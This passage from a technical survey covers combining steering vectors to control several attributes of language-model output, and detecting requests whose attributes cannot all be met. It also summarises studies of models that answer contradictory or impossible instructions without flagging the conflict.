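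On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The best earlier steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1% on the same tests. On toxic text, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14, so the gates seem to select the relevant vector.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed one component at a time and measured truthfulness. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points without the orthogonality penalty, by 3.9 without the penalty on frequent gating, and by 4.6 without the protection for text that is already fine. On this test, choosing where to intervene mattered more than the angle between the vectors. Each of the three tests measures a different attribute on its own questions, so the results don't show how often a single answer is truthful, unbiased and non-toxic.

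*Beyond Linear Steering* replaces fixed vectors with the gradient of a non-linear joint classifier. This gradient depends on the current activation, so the steering direction can change as the activation changes. Unlike the separate classifiers of LatentOps, a joint classifier can represent a relationship between behaviours, but labels for single behaviours may not be enough for it to learn the right one.

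### Activations the model wouldn't normally produce

A steered activation can have the right dot products and still be useless, because the later layers were trained only on activations from ordinary text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists this mismatch as one possible reason for incoherent output. Researchers usually describe the ordinary activations as lying on a thin surface called a manifold.

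*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely moves activations off the surface, and argues that this holds for trained models too. But a tiny departure may do no harm, so the important quantity is their distance from the surface. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage by assuming that the share of usable activations falls as steering gets stronger.

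Adding several steering vectors moves the activation farther than adding one, even if they are orthogonal. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41, and three add up to one of length 1.73. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that an effective steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. Rescaling the steered activation, as MAT-Steer does, restores its original length but weakens the effect of each vector. If the activation and two steering vectors all have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, rescaling reduces each vector's contribution to 0.58.

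Two newer approaches are meant to keep steered activations near the surface. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* uses a diffusion model, trained on activations, to move steered activations back towards ordinary ones. This improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering along the surface produces outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line does.

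### Does addition repeat the averaging mistake?

Kang and colleagues argue that adding steering vectors has looked unreliable because researchers used poor settings. They expect the effects of two vectors to combine if the attributes are independent and each vector has the right layer and strength. In the earlier work they review, one team summed several vectors into one and largely failed, while another added two vectors at different layers and succeeded. The two teams also steered different behaviours, so the comparison is only suggestive. Rebalancing sentiment and formality on MDLM supports their view more directly, because only the strengths changed and a combination that had mostly failed began to work.

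The opposing view applies the argument against averaging centres to steering vectors too, because a steering vector is a difference between averages. The overlap between two attributes may lie in a direction that can't be found from either average.

Adding vectors can reach points that averaging can't, though, if someone finds the right strengths. Suppose each vector leads from a starting point o to an attribute's centre. Adding both vectors to o gives c₁ + c₂ − o, whereas averaging the centres gives (c₁ + c₂)/2. In the earlier example with centres at (0.4, 0.3) and (7.6, 0.3), the attributes overlap at (4, 3), which no weighted average of the centres can reach. From o = (4, 0), the two vectors are (−3.6, 0.3) and (3.6, 0.3). Their sum leads to (4, 0.6), still far from the overlap, but with both strengths at 5 it leads to (4, 3).

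This works partly because the example has only two dimensions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, combinations of two vectors still reach only a plane, and the overlap may lie outside it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) makes this objection and proposes extracting a vector directly from texts that have both attributes, then checking whether the single-attribute vectors can be combined to produce it.

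That comparison could help settle the dispute. Researchers would need one set of texts with both attributes to compute the joint vector, and separate prompts for testing. They would compare the joint vector with the best weighted sum of the single vectors, tuning both equally well and matching them for fluency. If the sum produced both attributes together as often as the joint vector did, the main problem would be the choice of strength and layer. If the joint vector worked where every weighted sum failed, the single vectors would be missing a necessary direction. Repeating the test for attribute pairs with different cosines and different frequencies in ordinary text would separate the effect of the angle from that of rarity.

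None of these studies runs that full comparison. They mostly report averages, harmonic means or separate scores instead of joint success.

### Adding vectors for attributes that don't overlap

None of them deliberately tests a strictly empty combination either. Language and conciseness overlap, since short German answers exist, and positive sentiment, sport and formality overlap too. Ogasawara and colleagues come closest, asking for answers that are warm but not sycophantic. When they plotted their training examples along the two vectors, the region for this combination was mostly empty, even after the change of coordinates.

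| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, separate coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The percentages are the shares of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer. Separate coordinates recovered some of the warmth, but warmth stayed well below its unsteered level. The combination is only effectively empty, because a friend can be kind and still disagree. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that their examples of each trait often contain some of the other.

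They also prove that some activation exists for any values of the two coordinates, but this doesn't imply that the model can write a matching text. Plain addition also always produces an activation. If the vectors for positive and negative sentiment come from the same two sets of examples, they are exact opposites, and they cancel when added at the same layer with equal strengths. The model then writes as if unsteered, with no sign that the request was contradictory.

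## Detecting and handling combinations with no overlap

Sampling, searching the latent space, and logical argument can each help determine whether a combination of attributes is out of reach. Only a logical argument can prove that the attributes have no overlap at all.

### Sampling until a text succeeds

If a model produces a combination with probability p, then n independent texts all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after n failures:

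p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent samples all fail to show the combination, the 95% upper confidence bound on its share of outputs is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05. The share could still be 1% after 300 failures, or 0.1% after 3,000. No number of failures brings the bound to zero, so sampling can only show that a combination is effectively empty. A single genuine success proves that it isn't strictly empty.

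Classifier errors can affect whether a combination appears possible. If the classifier recognises only half of the texts that have the combination, such texts could still make up 0.2% of the model's output even when none are detected in 3,000 samples. If it wrongly accepts 1% of other texts, 3,000 samples of an impossible combination will include about 30 apparent successes, so a person should read the accepted texts.

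The bound also applies only to the model, prompt and sampling settings that produced the texts. A model already steered towards the combination is more likely to produce an example, which would equally prove that the combination exists. If the steered model produces none either, the resulting bound applies to that model, not the original.

### Checking the neighbours of a vector

One can check whether a candidate vector has training texts with every wanted attribute nearby in latent space. Intersection search already computes the necessary distances, but the check also needs a threshold for "nearby". One option is the typical distance from a training text to its K-th nearest neighbour with the same attribute. For example, if the wanted attributes are positive sentiment and the World topic, a candidate with K positive texts within that distance but no World texts is in a positive region, not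 an overlap.

The next step is to decode many texts from the vector and classify them:

| Every attribute nearby? | Decoded texts have all attributes? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The overlap is usable |
| Yes | No | The clouds overlap only geometrically, or the decoder loses an attribute |
| No | Yes | The decoder generalises beyond its training texts |
| No | No | The combination is out of reach for this system |

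Even the last result shows only effective emptiness, because a different encoder or more data could change it.

### Proving a contradiction

To prove that a combination has no overlap, you have to rule out every possible text, including those that no model would write. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, treats constraints as conflicting only if no possible output can satisfy them all, as when a prompt asks for both one sentence and three paragraphs. A tight word limit or a difficult subject doesn't count as a conflict.

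Some contradictions appear only after a little arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a program that rejects impossible sets of constraints before they reach a model. In one case, a three-paragraph text needed at least six sentences, but a requirement to hide a five-letter word limited it to five.

Constraints on averages can also contradict each other. A user can't have 80% of texts mention Paris and 80% not mention it, because every text does exactly one of the two, so the shares must add up to 100%. The conflict is less obvious if the user wants 80% positive texts, 80% sports texts and at most 50% that are both. At most 20% of texts can fail to be positive and at most 20% can fail to be about sports, so at most 40% lack at least one attribute and at least 60% must have both.

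A general test lists every pattern of attributes that a text can have, such as "positive, not about sport". It then looks for shares of these patterns that add up to 100% and meet all the targets. With k yes-or-no attributes there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, and linear programming either finds suitable shares or proves that none exist. To establish strict emptiness, the list can omit only patterns that the definitions exclude, not those that merely lack a known example.

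The theorem about the closest distribution assumes that the constraints can all be met together, and the fitting procedure of Khalifa and colleagues checks this only roughly. It adjusts the weights until the squared error between the targets and the estimated averages falls below 0.01. For the Paris request, the best possible result is 50% and 50%, which leaves a squared error of 0.18, so the procedure would never reach its stopping point. But for targets of 55% and 50%, the error can fall to 0.00125, so the procedure would accept them even though they are also impossible. It can also fail on a possible request if the sampled batch contains no text with a required feature, since reweighting can't create new text.

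### Smallest conflicts and smallest repairs

A user who knows only that a long request is impossible doesn't know which part to change. A smallest conflict is a set of constraints that can't all hold together, though removing any one of them would let the others hold. A repair is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest possible to satisfy together, so it must include at least one constraint from every conflict. The smallest repair removes the fewest constraints.

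Yang, Chu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to engineering in *A Property-Registry Contract for Retrieve-or-Refuse Thermal-Mechanical Lattice Search*. Their program searches 26,543 combinations of a material and a lattice, which is a repeating porous structure. Of these, 1,900 have a relative density of at most 0.15 and 1,301 have a stiffness of at least 100 gigapascals (GPa), but none has both. If an engineer asks for both, the program refuses the request, reports the conflict, and calculates that the engineer could either raise the density limit to 0.326 or lower the stiffness limit to 36.5 GPa.

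To find the conflicts, the program marks which catalogue entries satisfy each constraint and checks every subset of constraints for a shared entry. It then keeps the impossible subsets that contain no smaller impossible subset. Eight constraints have only 256 subsets, so the check takes milliseconds. With more than eight, the program still refuses an impossible request but doesn't diagnose it. Three of the published requests show why the diagnosis is useful:

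| Request | Smallest conflicts | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Density ≤ 0.15, stiffness ≥ 100 | Density with stiffness | Relax either one |
| Density ≤ 0.18, stiffness ≥ 50, conductivity ≥ 60 | Density with stiffness; density with conductivity | Relax density |
| Density ≤ 0.20, stiffness ≥ 40, conductivity ≥ 40 | All three together | Relax any one |

In the last request, every pair of constraints has at least 67 matching entries, so checking pairs would have missed the conflict.

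The smallest repair may remove the constraint that matters most. In the second request, an engineer who can't accept a higher density has to relax both of the other limits. Yang and colleagues tested this on 211 impossible requests where the density and cost limits had to stay fixed. The first of the smallest repairs kept both limits in 133 cases, while a search that protected them from the start kept them in all 211. The user therefore has to say which limits are essential before the program chooses a repair.

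Rounding a suggested limit can make a repair fail. The lightest lattice that is stiff enough for the first request has a density of 0.32503, so a suggested limit of 0.325 excludes it. With ordinary rounding to three significant figures, 109 of 216 suggested repairs failed when the program searched again. Rounding the limits outward made all 216 work. These tests evaluate the search itself, and Yang and colleagues did not study whether engineers prefer a refusal to a near miss.

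The same method could work for text if a collection labelled for every attribute replaced the catalogue. In the earlier example, three texts each lacked a different one of the attributes positive, sport and non-toxic. The smallest conflict there contains all three attributes, and dropping any one leaves a text that matches the other two. But a conflict within a collection shows only effective emptiness, because someone could still write the missing text. The catalogue has the same limitation, since a suitable lattice may exist but be missing from it.

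### Choosing a response

| Response | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a constraint | A milder version is possible, such as "hopeful" instead of "joyful" | The milder version may not be good enough |
| Change the weights | The overlap exists, but one attribute dominates | Without an overlap, it only decides which attribute to lose |
| Drop an attribute | One attribute matters much less than the others | The text no longer meets the request |
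| Collect data | Suitable texts exist but are rare or missing | It can't help if the combination is strictly empty |
| Tell the user | The user can revise the request | The system has to detect the problem first |
| Decline | A partial result would be useless or misleading | A mistaken refusal withholds a possible text |

Better data or different weights may be enough to handle an effectively empty combination, but a strictly empty one requires a change to the request, which the user is usually best placed to choose. A system can tell the user about the conflict and still give a partial answer. If asked for exactly five sentences and at least ten, for example, it could write five and explain why it ignored the other limit.

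### Why most methods return a text anyway

Most controlled generation methods have no step that could report failure. An average of centres always exists, every point has nearest neighbours, and gradient flow can settle on a compromise that satisfies neither classifier. The decoder then turns whatever vector it receives into text. Rejection sampling is an exception, because it returns nothing until a text passes the filter.

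Yang and colleagues compared their program with two searches that always return a result. For the request with density at most 0.15 and stiffness at least 100 GPa, a nearest-neighbour search returned a tungsten lattice with a density of 0.257 and a stiffness of 81 GPa, which violates both limits. A search that penalised violations returned one with a stiffness of 99.5 GPa, just below the minimum, and a density of 0.317, more than twice the maximum.

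An engineer can at least compare those numbers with the request. Someone who asks for negative world news and gets a film review can see the mistake, but a small loss of positivity or formality is harder to notice, especially across thousands of texts. A system could check each text with a classifier and report which attributes are missing. It could also stop after 3,000 failed attempts and tell the user that the combination makes up at most about 0.1% of the model's output.

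### Contradictory instructions to language models

Instruction-following models often don't tell the user about a conflict, even when they can detect it. *ConInstruct* added contradictory constraints to requests for emails, stories and other texts. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on F1, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. When given only the instruction, it alerted the user in just 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

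With instructions in the prompt to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1% without those instructions. But it also asked on 40% of requests that had no conflict.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with opposing roles, such as an affirming and a challenging adviser. The researchers gave five small and mid-sized models two roles of equal authority. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When carrying out a task, they did not mention the conflict in 50% of responses and stated that the roles were incompatible in only 7%.

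The same models took one side in 45% of their responses, attempted a compromise in 30%, answered separately for each role in 23% and refused in 2%. Of the compromises, 35% leaned towards one role. Not pointing out the conflict may sometimes be reasonable, because opposing roles don't always require different answers to a particular question.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests conflicts in which no reply can satisfy both instructions. For instance, two instructions require different capitalisation for the same field name. When replies from 14 open-weight models followed one of the two instructions, at most 2.92% of those replies flagged the conflict or hedged. The count relies on keywords, so it may miss some warnings, but most replies clearly gave none.

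The order of conflicting instructions often determines which one a model follows, but the favored position varies. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, that fell to 23% to 63%. *ConInstruct* found that models were more likely to follow later constraints, even within one message. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *ConInstruct* added its conflicts to much longer instructions, so neither result gives users a dependable rule.

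Models also attempt tasks that are impossible for other reasons. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Two thirds of the baseless answers contained no caveat. For theoretical impossibilities, which include contradictory constraints, the failure rate fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For requests that named plausible but nonexistent software, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

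One reason for such failures may be that models look for a solution when the task requires proving that none exists. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examined how models reason about logical formulas. Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of the formulas that had a solution but only 15.9% of those that didn't. In 80% of its responses to formulas without a solution, it answered that one existed. When its reasoning failed, it checked candidate solutions more and searched for contradictions less.

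A model's refusal doesn't prove that a combination is impossible either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models seemed good at recognising problems with no solution only because they also reported "no solution" for many solvable ones. They seemed to be influenced more by a problem's difficulty than by whether it had a solution. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, try to train models to tell the two cases apart, using questions with inserted contradictions.

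Newer models can reliably recognise impossible requests when the prompt lists a suitable response as an option. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose between acting, asking a question and relaxing a constraint in problems such as scheduling a meeting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 impossible cases. None of those responses passed the original check for a complete repair, at least partly because the prompt didn't consistently specify where to put the resulting action.

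GPT-6 Astra mostly made the opposite error, with 303 of its 321 wrong decisions coming in the 2,160 cases where it already had enough information to act. Clearer instructions about the required response improved its decisions in a related test. Since every prompt listed relaxing a constraint as an option, the study doesn't show how often the model would raise a conflict unprompted while writing ordinary text.
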